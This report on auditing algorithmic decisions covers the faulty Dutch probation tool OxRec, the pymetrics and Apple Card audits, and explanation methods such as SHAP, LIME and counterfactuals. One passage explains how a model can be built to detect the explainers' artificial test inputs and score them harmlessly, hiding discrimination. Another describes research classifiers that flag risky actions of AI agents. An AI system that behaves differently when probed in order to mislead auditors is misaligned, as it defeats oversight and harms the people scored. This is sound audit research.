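To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did. The second calculation also reproduced how the service had dropped two of the original questions, on migration background and severe mental illness.

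| Result across all combinations | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1.0 percentage point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the English version of the Inspectorate's press release, reported this as a wrong risk estimate in about a quarter of the recommendations. That overstates the finding in two ways, because the share with a wrong category was 21%, and it was a share of combinations, not recommendations. When the member of parliament Struijs repeated the figure of a quarter, State Secretary Van Bruggen answered with 21% and 6% in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*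 (2026), but he too used the wrong unit, calling them shares of cases.

The difference matters because some combinations are far more common than others. Suppose a tool has ten possible combinations of answers and an error changes the category for two of them, or 20%. If half of all offenders have one of those two combinations, the error affects 50% of offenders, but if hardly any do, it affects almost no one.

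One of the dropped questions was about severe mental illness. A calculation that gives every combination equal weight should include as many people with such an illness as without, but Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led OxRec's development, puts the actual share in comparable groups at no more than 3%. The 21% also combines programming errors with a deliberate choice. The service left out migration background because it believed using it would violate the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination, so part of the measured "error" comes from omitting a question that the service would not want to restore. The inspectors did not publish separate figures for each fault.

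In a reply to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel argued that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. He did not explain how they calculated that average, which makes a large difference. In the Inspectorate's results for any reoffending, 75% of combinations came out too low and the rest too high. If the overestimates may offset the underestimates, the average error is

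0.75 × (−4.9) + 0.25 × 6.2 ≈ −2.1 percentage points

which is much smaller than either figure in the table. A low average is also little comfort to a person whose risk moves from 49.5% to 50.5% and whose report to the judge now reads "high".

The service could settle most of this by running the correct and faulty versions on the answers officers entered. The inspectors pointed out that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, so the answers appear to exist. Until somebody runs this comparison, the number of people who received a wrong category is unknown.

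### Swedish weights and other criticism

Fazel also rejected the charge that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because his team had adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results. Both sides are partly right, because the team used Dutch data to adjust the general level of the predictions but kept the Swedish weights that distinguish one person from another. Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They then lowered everybody's prediction by the same factor, so that the average matched the observed rate. If one person had a predicted risk of 40% and another 20%, a factor of 0.8 would turn these into 32% and 16%, and the first person's risk would still be twice the second's.

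The definitions also changed for 11 of the 13 questions, but the weights are still based on the Swedish ones. For example, somebody in Sweden had a job if they earned a wage for at least four hours a month, while the Dutch definition also includes voluntary work and caring for one's children. OxRec was also worse at ranking Dutch people by risk. The chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands; guessing would give 0.5.

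Fazel stressed that the developers had no part in the faulty local software. That is a good answer to the swap and the wrong drug weight, but a weaker one to the missing question about severe mental illness, which the developers' own Dutch study had already left out for lack of data. The omission may be acceptable in a study of a whole population, but an officer who knows that a suspect has psychoses cannot enter this, and the software then underestimates that person's risk.

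Two remaining questions, about income and the suspect's neighbourhood, may stand in for ethnic origin. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could do this. The service replied that OxRec asked nothing about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect weakens the case for using the score, because under the criteria of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights an organisation may use such a stand-in only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions. The inspectors found that the service had taken no steps in five years to measure or reduce possible discrimination. It had also never carried out the privacy assessment that the GDPR requires for these tools. In answers published by the lower house of parliament, the government said it would remove variables only if they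 proved to discriminate without justification.

The service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no programming errors in them. They did find that "high" begins at a risk of 19.6% in one of these tools, STATIC-99R, but at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violence in OxRec. Officers using STATIC-99R see the points for each question and the category but no percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same risk in both tools.

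### Did the wrong scores change the advice?

Officers' final judgements agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases. Officers may have followed the tool, or both may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. In interviews, some officers said they gave the score as much weight as their own estimate and that it could decide a doubtful case, while others said they could depart from it if they gave reasons. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

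The software made the question harder to answer because it showed officers the score and then immediately asked for their final judgement. If it had recorded their own estimates before showing the score, investigators could now count how often officers changed their minds and in which direction.

Rutte and Van Bruggen both told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults led to different advice, let alone different sentences, because advice always involves a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. That is probably true for any one suspect, but an analyst could still look for an effect across the whole group. This would mean comparing people whom the software wrongly rated medium with similar people whom it rightly rated high, to see whether officers judged the first group more leniently. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl,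 2026) reports that Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, one of the three organisations that make up the service, could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely, which remains an impression without such a comparison.

The service reacted slowly. The inspectors informed its directors of their first findings in July 2025, but officers didn't stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, they would have used it about 25,000 more times in between, including some after the swap was fixed. Van Bruggen defended the delay, saying that staff needed new working arrangements, such as having a colleague review each assessment. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

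### Is such a formula AI?

The service had not prepared for the EU's AI Act because it did not regard OxRec as AI. The tool does not keep learning while in use, and its weights have not changed since 2016. The inspectors replied that the Act does not require a system to adapt after release. In their view, OxRec qualifies because its weights were learned from examples with known outcomes, which is machine learning. They classified it as high-risk. Most of the duties apply to it from August 2030 because it is an existing system used by a public authority.

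Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the inspectors about adaptation but are less certain about the rest. The Act covers systems that "infer" how to produce an output, so whether it applies depends on how much a system must work out for itself. With Cox regression, people decide which factors count and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that people didn't specify, for example that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

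This answer is incomplete, as Bijlsma and colleagues acknowledge. The method behind many spam filters also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists routinely call it machine learning. The label often depends on the user's profession. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. A broad reading could bring ordinary statistics in education, medicine and lending under the Act, while a narrow one could exempt a score that influences whether somebody goes to prison, a use the Act classes as high-risk.

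The inspectors exempted the three tools for sexual offences because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt this decision, since those rules rest on statistical research too.

The dispute affects which legal duties an auditor tests, but not whether the software calculates correctly. An audit department that examines only systems listed as AI could have missed OxRec.

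### Why nobody noticed for seven years

OxRec was more transparent than most systems that auditors encounter. Its developers had published the weights and formulas, and officers reported the results to the suspect, the prosecutor and the judge. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, explains the categories and the officer's role. The service updated the entry in December 2025 but did not mention the faults, which its directors had learned of five months earlier. A reader could not tell from the entry that the software worked differently from the design it described.

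The inspectors blamed a lack of control rather than a lack of information. No single person or committee was responsible for the tools, knowledge of them was scattered across the three organisations, and the service had too few software tests to catch the errors. The scientific validation could not have caught these errors either, because the researchers had tested their own formula before the service put its version into use.

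Replaying old cases would only have reproduced the faulty scores. An auditor needed to recalculate a few people's scores from their answers, using the published formulas. The auditor should compare the percentages, because the swap altered nearly all of them. Even one case would probably have been enough, unless the auditor picked a short-term prisoner without a drug problem. An auditor who compared only the categories would need more cases. If 25% of the categories were wrong, as the press release suggested, 11 random cases would have a 96% chance of including at least one error. At the report's 21.2%, the chance is 93%, provided that real cases go wrong as often as the simulated combinations.

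Either test would take an afternoon. The tester needs to understand the formula and work out the expected answer from the developers' publication instead of asking the programmer for it.

### A company that invited its auditors

Pymetrics made software that recommended job applicants to employers based on computer games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each employer, the company trained a model on the game results of successful employees, then looked for applicants who played similarly. Computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston audited the system with the company's consent, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues described the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

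They mainly asked whether the software carried out the fairness test that pymetrics said it did, the four-fifths rule. US authorities use this rule of thumb to detect possible discrimination in hiring. It says that an employer should select every group at a rate at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a model recommends 50 of 100 men, it passes if it also recommends 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, but fails if it recommends only 38, a ratio of 0.76.

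The researchers had access to source code, documentation and data, and could question staff. They also checked whether the models used information about sex or ethnic origin directly, whether anyone could get around the fairness test, and what protected the process against human error. They concluded that pymetrics had implemented the test correctly, which the OxRec case shows should not be taken for granted.

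Critics questioned the audit's independence. Pymetrics paid the university for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were employees of the company, including its chief executive. These ties do not show that the result was wrong, but readers have to trust that the researchers would have published an unfavorable result just as prominently.

The audit's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. A model can pass the four-fifths rule and still choose applicants almost at random, because random choice treats groups equally. The audit did not establish whether skill at the games predicts skill at the job, which is what a rejected applicant would most want to know. It covered how the system works in general, but not why it had turned down particular people.

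### Apple Card applicants

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences. In response, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in the state, opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and made the credit decisions.

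A regulator can require a bank to hand over evidence. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of documents, interviewed people from the bank and Apple as well as customers who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It looked for two kinds of discrimination: treating women differently because of their sex, and applying neutral rules that put them at an unjustified disadvantage.

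It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. In the cases customers had complained about, the bank could point to differences in factors such as credit history, income and existing debt. Some couples had assumed that shared finances would give them the same limit, but a spouse who only has permission to use the other's card often has less credit history than the account holder. However, the Department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, because applicants could not get a satisfactory explanation at the time.

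An auditor's conclusion depends on which customers they compare. Suppose women in a bank's data have shorter credit histories on average because the family's loans were in their husbands' names. An analyst who compares men and women with equally long histories may find that the bank treats them alike, even though women receive lower limits overall. Both findings can be true, and whether the lower limits are a violation depends on the law. The Department argued that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed modernising.

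### What each kind of access revealed

The kind of outcome data the New York regulator used could have revealed a problem with OxRec. Comparing predictions with later convictions would have shown that prisoners reoffended more often than predicted and other people less often. But outdated Swedish weights might produce a similar pattern, so the inspectors needed the source code to identify the swap and the version history to establish how long it had been there.

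Comparing groups can also miss errors in individual decisions. If Goldman Sachs's software had mistakenly cut everyone's credit limit by a tenth, a comparison of men and women would not have shown it, because both groups would have been affected equally. To find the mistake, an auditor would have had to recalculate individual limits from the bank's credit policy, or read the code as the researchers did at pymetrics.

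Legal powers affected what investigators could ask as well as what they could see. The inspectors began by asking whether the probation service used algorithms responsibly, a broad question that led them to examine the training podcast as well as the code. Nobody could have compelled Pymetrics to accept an audit of whether its games predict performance at work.

The New York investigation was the only one of the three that explained decisions about particular people, which it could do because the bank had kept the information behind each applicant's credit limit. The Dutch inspectors could calculate what OxRec should have shown for any possible suspect, but the service had no record of what its officers thought before they saw the score.

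## What can explanation methods tell an auditor?

An auditor who replays the March refusal can confirm that the stored model gives 0.34 on the stored inputs, but cannot see which inputs pushed the score above the limit. Some models are simple enough for a person to find this out by reading them. For the others, data scientists run a further calculation, called a post hoc explanation, after the model has produced its score.

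*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes global from local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all applicants, and a local one concerns a single output. Validators mostly want global explanations, but an auditor investigating one refusal needs a local one.

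### Models that people can read

The simplest readable model is a points table, like the formula behind the Dutch probation service's OxRec tool. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model has one curve for each input and adds up the values read off the curves.

The auditor can use any of these methods to examine what rule the model applies and compare it with the credit policy. If the curve for income shows predicted risk rising between €2,500 and €2,800 a month, the auditor can ask the data scientist why, without waiting for an applicant in that range.

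A model's readability depends on its size. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or branching points. A decision tree that uses three questions per applicant has at most seven branching points, because later questions depend on earlier answers, while one that uses ten can have 1,023. An auditor can still follow one applicant's path through the larger tree, but can't understand the whole policy.

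### Shapley attributions

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group.

Take a simplified version of the bank's model with only two inputs, income and debt. To find the score with debt "unknown", the computer keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debts of other people from the comparison group one after another, and averages the resulting scores. This gives four values for each group:

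| What the model knows about her | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Income only | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Debt only | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Income and debt | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Start with all applicants. If the model learns her income first, the score rises by 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. If it learns her income after her debt, the score rises by 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

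income: (0.08 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.10

debt: (0.10 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.12

The two attributions add up to 0.22, exactly the gap between her score and the group's average. Income contributes more when it is added second because the inputs interact. In this model, a low income is worse for somebody who also has high debts.

The same calculation for approved applicants gives:

income: (0.12 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.18

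debt: (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10

As with the points-based scores under Regulation B, changing the comparison group changes the main reason given for the same decision. Both reasons are correct, because debt contributes most to the difference between her and the average applicant, while income contributes most to the difference between her and approved applicants. A refused applicant probably cares more about the comparison with approved applicants.

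An auditor must therefore record the comparison group along with every attribution. The record should identify the stored dataset, because "approved applicants" is a group that changes every month. The bank should also choose the group before it makes the decisions. Otherwise, it could try both groups and report whichever reason is less awkward.

Nobody can check an explanation that gives a factor's impact as a percentage without knowing the comparison group. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample explanation from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors telling a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. In the loan case, income has a 45% impact compared with all applicants and 64% compared with approved ones.

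For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the dependence on the group is visible in the formula that Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − group's average)

Suppose the debt-to-income ratio has a weight of 0.4 and the applicant's ratio is 0.45. The attribution is 0.08 if the group average is 0.25, and 0.12 if the group average is 0.15.

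How the computer fills in unknown inputs also matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such numbers, distinguishes an interventional from a conditional version. The interventional version draws the missing debt from anyone in the group, while the conditional version draws it from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs. Suppose the model ignores postcodes, but people in her postcode tend to have low incomes. The conditional version can still give her postcode a positive attribution, because the postcode reveals something about her income. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes should therefore choose the interventional version, but it can create unrealistic people, such as somebody with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, and the model may give them odd scores.

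With two inputs there are four combinations of known and unknown, but with 20 there are more than a million. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on a visual tool for comparing explanations, describes KernelSHAP, which estimates the result from a sample of combinations, and TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees. TreeSHAP does not use random sampling, so an auditor who reruns it with the same settings should get the same numbers. For KernelSHAP, the bank should store the random seed and the number of samples.

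### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simple model to approximate a complicated one for applications similar to one applicant's. It makes, say, 1,000 copies of her application with slightly different incomes and debts, and runs them through the bank's model. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her application. In this linear model, her predicted risk might rise by 0.03 for every additional €100 of monthly debt payments.

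The auditor here needs to know how strongly the score reacts to each input near this applicant's values, which SHAP does not measure. If the bank's model is linear and her debt payments equal the group's average, SHAP gives debt an attribution of zero, because debt does not move her score away from the group's average. LIME still gives a slope of 0.03. An auditor who compared the two results without knowing that they measure different things would suspect an error.

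LIME's explanation also depends on how much the copies may differ from the original. Suppose the bank's model is built from decision trees, and her score stays the same for any income below €2,000 a month but drops by 0.06 above it. She earns €1,800. If the copies vary her income by up to €100, income appears to have no effect, but if they vary it by up to €500, it appears to matter because some of the copies have incomes above €2,000.

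*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that when the calculation is repeated for the same person, LIME's values vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Sorting ages into bands before explaining the predictions changed LIME's ranking of the inputs less than rerunning LIME did. The paper warns that this may not show robustness, because random variation may be hiding a real effect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable in its tests, and notes that users of LIME must decide how many inputs its simple model may contain. An auditor who receives a LIME explanation should ask for at least ten runs with different seeds and check whether the main reason stays the same.

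### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. They consider counterfactuals more suitable than technical explanations for ordinary consumers.

An auditor can check a counterfactual more easily than any other post hoc explanation. The auditor enters the changed values into the stored model and sees whether the score crosses the threshold, without needing a comparison group.

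Choosing among the possible answers is difficult. Suppose the applicant's score would fall from 0.34 to 0.29 if she either paid off €1,200 of debt or earned €150 more a month. Which change is smaller depends on how the programmer weighs a euro of debt against a euro of income. A search program may also return a useless change, such as being five years older, unless someone specifies which inputs people can change.

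An applicant with a score of 0.29 would pass the bank's limit of 0.30, but the software sends every score within 0.05 of the limit to a loan officer. The software would have proposed an approval, and an officer would have reviewed it. To avoid the review, the applicant would have needed a score below 0.25. An auditor should therefore run counterfactuals through the whole loan software rather than the model alone.

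A counterfactual may also stop being true, because it describes the March model, which the bank may have replaced by the time she has paid off the debt.

### Reason codes

American lenders have long used reason codes, short standard phrases such as "debt too high relative to income", to meet their legal duty to explain refusals. With a modern model, a lender can calculate attributions, pick the inputs that raised the risk most, look up the phrase for each and print up to four in the refusal letter. The auditor checks whether the letter matches the calculation.

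The lookup table needs as much attention as the attributions. Suppose three inputs concern payment history, with attributions of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, while debt has 0.05 and income 0.04. If the software ranks inputs one by one, debt comes first. If it first adds up the attributions of inputs that share a phrase, payment history comes first with 0.08. Either rule can be reasonable, but the bank has to record which one it uses, and each change to the table needs a date and an approval.

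Reason codes can also describe the wrong part of the system. If a business rule refuses everyone who has lived in the country for less than a year, the model's score plays no part in those refusals. Software that always takes its reasons from the model would still print "income too low". The auditor can find such cases by selecting refused applicants whose scores were good enough for approval.

### Do different methods agree?

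Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another.

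The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how a neural network's output changes when an input changes very slightly. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants with seven inputs each, taken from assessments with COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Another covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each.

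For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because there are more ways to rank 20 inputs differently. For news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order.

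Some of the higher scores also deserve caution. One measure was the share of one method's top five inputs that were also in the other's. With only seven inputs, any two lists of five share at least three, so this measure cannot fall below 60%, and two random lists would average 71%.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to users of explanation methods, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. KernelSHAP was the popular choice, but this does not show that its explanations were correct.

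*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that much of this disagreement proves little, because methods that measure different things should give different results, just as a scale and a thermometer do. The guide proposes that users first check that both methods explain the same output, for example the probability rather than the yes-or-no decision, and treat the inputs in the same way. They should then compare the baselines and the treatment of unknown inputs, and measure how far each result is from one calculated with many more samples. Under this approach, the methods really disagree only if they still conflict after these checks. This is sensible advice for an auditor, but it does not help an applicant whose bank chose one of the methods without considering what it measures.

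Recent studies of credit models show only partial agreement between explanation methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across a credit dataset, but LIME's top input, outright home ownership, ranked only eleventh under SHAP. Such differences in ranking would be a problem for a lender who can list only four reasons in a letter, but not for a validator who wants to know roughly what drives the model. On the German loan data, *XALIGN* found that several methods gave similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. It treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely.

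Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence if the developers aimed for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train neural networks so that explanation methods agree more often. This may make the model easier to explain, but an auditor can no longer treat two matching explanations as independent confirmation. The auditor could tell from the training settings whether the developers used this technique.

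### Models built to mislead

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model for which these two methods give harmless-looking explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial applicants, which often look different from real ones. A dishonest developer can add a step that detects the artificial applicants and scores them by a non-discriminatory rule, while real applicants still get the discriminatory one. The explanation then accurately describes only how the system treats the artificial applicants.

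*SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend explanations against such attacks. An auditor with full access can check the system more directly, by reading the code for any step that sorts applicants before scoring them and by comparing the actual scores of similar real people from different groups. Neither check depends on LIME or SHAP. An outsider who can only send inputs and receive explanations can't make these checks, and the company that provides the explanations may have an interest in the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research concluding that post hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, because a decision usually has several possible explanations and nobody can prove that any one of them is the true reason.

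Most misleading explanations probably have more ordinary causes, such as an outdated comparison group or a lookup table that nobody maintained. The auditor can find these causes by recalculating the explanations in a few letters.

### Equally accurate models, different answers

Suppose a data scientist trains two models that each judge 90 of 100 past borrowers correctly. If the models are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20 of the 100. One may refuse an applicant whom the other would accept, and the bank can't use accuracy to choose between them. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. According to Thackshanaramana, Marx and colleagues defined the term and began to measure the effect in 2020.

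No explanation of the chosen model will show that a different model would have approved the loan. The auditor has to ask the data scientist for the other candidate models and run the application through them. If four of ten equally accurate models would have approved the loan, the refusal was partly due to chance. The bank could send such cases to a loan officer, who would need to know why they were referred. It can identify these cases only if it kept the models it rejected.

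Thackshanaramana tested whether SHAP gives the same reasons for a decision when two models agree on it. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, across 24 datasets, the two rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed for models of the same type, such as two built from decision trees, but often differed between a tree model and a linear model. One cause is that a linear model cannot represent interactions, like the one between income and debt in the loan example, and has to spread their effect over other inputs. More training data would not remove this difference.

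However, the models in these pairs matched only in their yes-or-no answers. Two models can both refuse an applicant with scores of 0.31 and 0.60, and the reasons for such different scores are unlikely to be identical. The result is also less worrying for an auditor who wants to know why the bank refused this loan, since only the model the bank used is relevant. It matters much more to an auditor who asks whether the specification was right. If debt explains the refusal in one model and income explains it in another, the explanation describes the chosen model and is poor evidence about what makes people default.

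Thackshanaramana also proposes a score that predicts which people's explanations will be stable across model types. This score, the guide to reporting attributions, and the tools for comparing methods are the main advances since 2022. Auditors now have better ways to recognise unreliable explanations, but still no accepted test that proves an explanation correct.

### Should banks use only readable models?

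In 2019, the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some people. If a simple imitation gives the same decision as a bank's model for 90% of 200,000 applicants, it misdescribes 20,000 decisions, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is among them.

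This argument applies more strongly to LIME than to SHAP. TreeSHAP does not imitate the model's decisions, and its attributions add up exactly to the difference between the score and the comparison group's average. But it still reduces a complicated calculation to one number per input, so it may not show that a low income counted only because debt was high.

Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income and debt, a carefully built readable model usually predicts about as well as a complex one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a report in which Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute also question whether complex models are always more accurate.

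Opponents of a ban argue that it would have drawbacks. The European Banking Authority sees a trade-off between performance and explainability. Suppose a complex model would identify 200 more future defaulters a year than a simpler one, without rejecting any more good customers. At a loss of €7,000 each, the bank would save €1.4 million, and 200 people would avoid a debt they could not repay. A better model can also approve people whom a cruder one rejects. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that prohibiting complex models could stop banks and insurers from managing their risks well.

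OxRec's formula was public and readable, but this did not prevent seven years of faulty scores. It did let inspectors pinpoint the errors, because they could check the scores against the published formula. For a model of two thousand trees, they would have needed the developers' original file to do the same.

For ordinary credit decisions, Rudin has the better case, since the inputs are few and meaningful and the bank has to explain every refusal. Each bank can measure the size of the sacrifice by training a readable model on the same loans as the complex one and comparing the two on loans that neither has seen. An auditor should expect to find this comparison in the file of every complex model. As a compromise, a developer can restrict a complex model during training, for example so that higher debts never lower the predicted risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 study that proposes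 such restrictions for credit models to improve both their predictions and their readability.

Her argument is weaker for free text and images, because nobody has yet built a readable model that handles these as well as a large neural network.

### What supervisors accept

Few supervisors prescribe an explanation method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names rather than for the BIS, found that most rules on model risk do not mention explainability. The need to explain a model follows from other duties, such as having validators judge whether it is sound. They also point out that banks have to apply these rules most strictly to risky and complex models, even though these are the hardest to explain. Their review dates from September 2025, before the United States replaced its guidance.

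Supervisors differ most over models that banks buy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says banks must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Japan's supervisor accepts that banks may have to validate such models with the best information available. The Japanese position is more realistic, because suppliers' models left half of the firms in a 2024 British survey with only a partial understanding of the AI they used. SHAP was one of the two most common explanation methods in that survey.

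In July 2025 the insurance supervisors' association suggested that insurers might have to use a tool such as SHAP or LIME as a condition for running a complex model, and should recognise the tool's limitations. If the risks are high and the tools are weak, insurers could consider a simpler model. The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA has made explainability one of the key points that banks must consider, according to *Explainability of an AI system*, a banking-law commentary on cdbf.ch.

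Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors could require several explanation methods for a complex model, since a single method may not be informative enough, and could make developers justify choosing it over a simpler one. But they would also let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. The bank would have to regularly test whether the results are repeatable, monitor the outputs, keep humans involved and be ready to switch the model off quickly.

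Such a waiver would shift the auditor's work from explanations to performance. The bank would have to prove the model's advantage on recent loans as well as those from the year of approval, because an advantage of two percentage points can disappear when the economy changes. A waiver from the supervisor would not release the bank from its legal duty to give applicants reasons.

The proposals are stricter for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of loan. They could also raise the output floor, which stops a bank's own model from reducing the requirement below a set share of the standard method's result. A floor limits the damage from a wrong model even if nobody can explain the model, but there is no obvious equivalent safeguard for a person whose application the bank wrongly refuses.

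In August 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub launched Project Noor with the authorities in Hong Kong and the UK to build prototypes that explain banks' models to supervisors, as reported in A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

### Looking inside the model

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all work by changing a model's inputs and observing how its output changes. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines the model's internal computations. In finance, researchers have mostly applied it to language models, which a bank might use to read an applicant's letter or summarise a loan officer's notes.

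A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number usually relates to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a short list of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as credit risk. Another language model then suggests a label for each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

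In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), working at the British bank Barclays, invented a few biased sentences about loan applicants, found the features that responded to them, and calculated what share of all active features these made up. A sentence that called a single mother's loan risky scored 0.41, and a neutral one about income and debt scored 0.25. The software flagged three of the five sentences in the published results, and all three were biased. Five invented sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate. The test also detects biased wording rather than biased decisions. An auditor could check whether a system treats single mothers worse by changing only that detail in real applications and comparing the decisions.

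The researchers' next paper, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), concerns AI agents, language models that carry out a task in steps and can use tools such as a database or a payment system. Before each step, a simple classifier uses the features to predict whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action would be. Tatsat and Shater tested the classifier with two openly available models, on steps it had not seen in training.

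The classifier correctly judged whether a tool was necessary in 75.3% of cases for one model and 71.4% for the other, where guessing would give about half. Its accuracy for risk was higher, at 90.3% and 88.5%, but most actions in the data were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. Its results on high-risk actions are more useful. It recognised 49 of 69 for the first model and 61 of 89 for the second, missing roughly three in ten.

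A classifier using the raw activations predicted better than one using the features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. That advantage is modest. Some labels for risk make sense, such as "password creation, security management". But the strongest signs that an agent needed a tool included "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which give an auditor little to put in a report.

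To check whether the features mattered, Tatsat and Shater removed the ten strongest and repeated the prediction. For one model, this reversed 4 of 10 predictions, while removing random features changed almost nothing. For the other, removing even 200 features reversed only one prediction. The experiment tested the classifier, not the agent. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that these features cause the agent to use a tool, which would require changing the features while the agent runs.

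*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) looks for internal features connected with Bitcoin, then strengthens or suppresses them while the model runs to see whether its choice between investments changes. A bank can monitor a preference if one identifiable feature accounts for it, but if the preference is spread across the whole network, the bank can only test the model's outputs.

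None of this is routine in banks yet. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the system as a research setup. An auditor doesn't need these methods for a credit model made of decision trees, because TreeSHAP works directly on the model's structure and anyone with the model file can follow an applicant's path through each tree.

### What each method can prove

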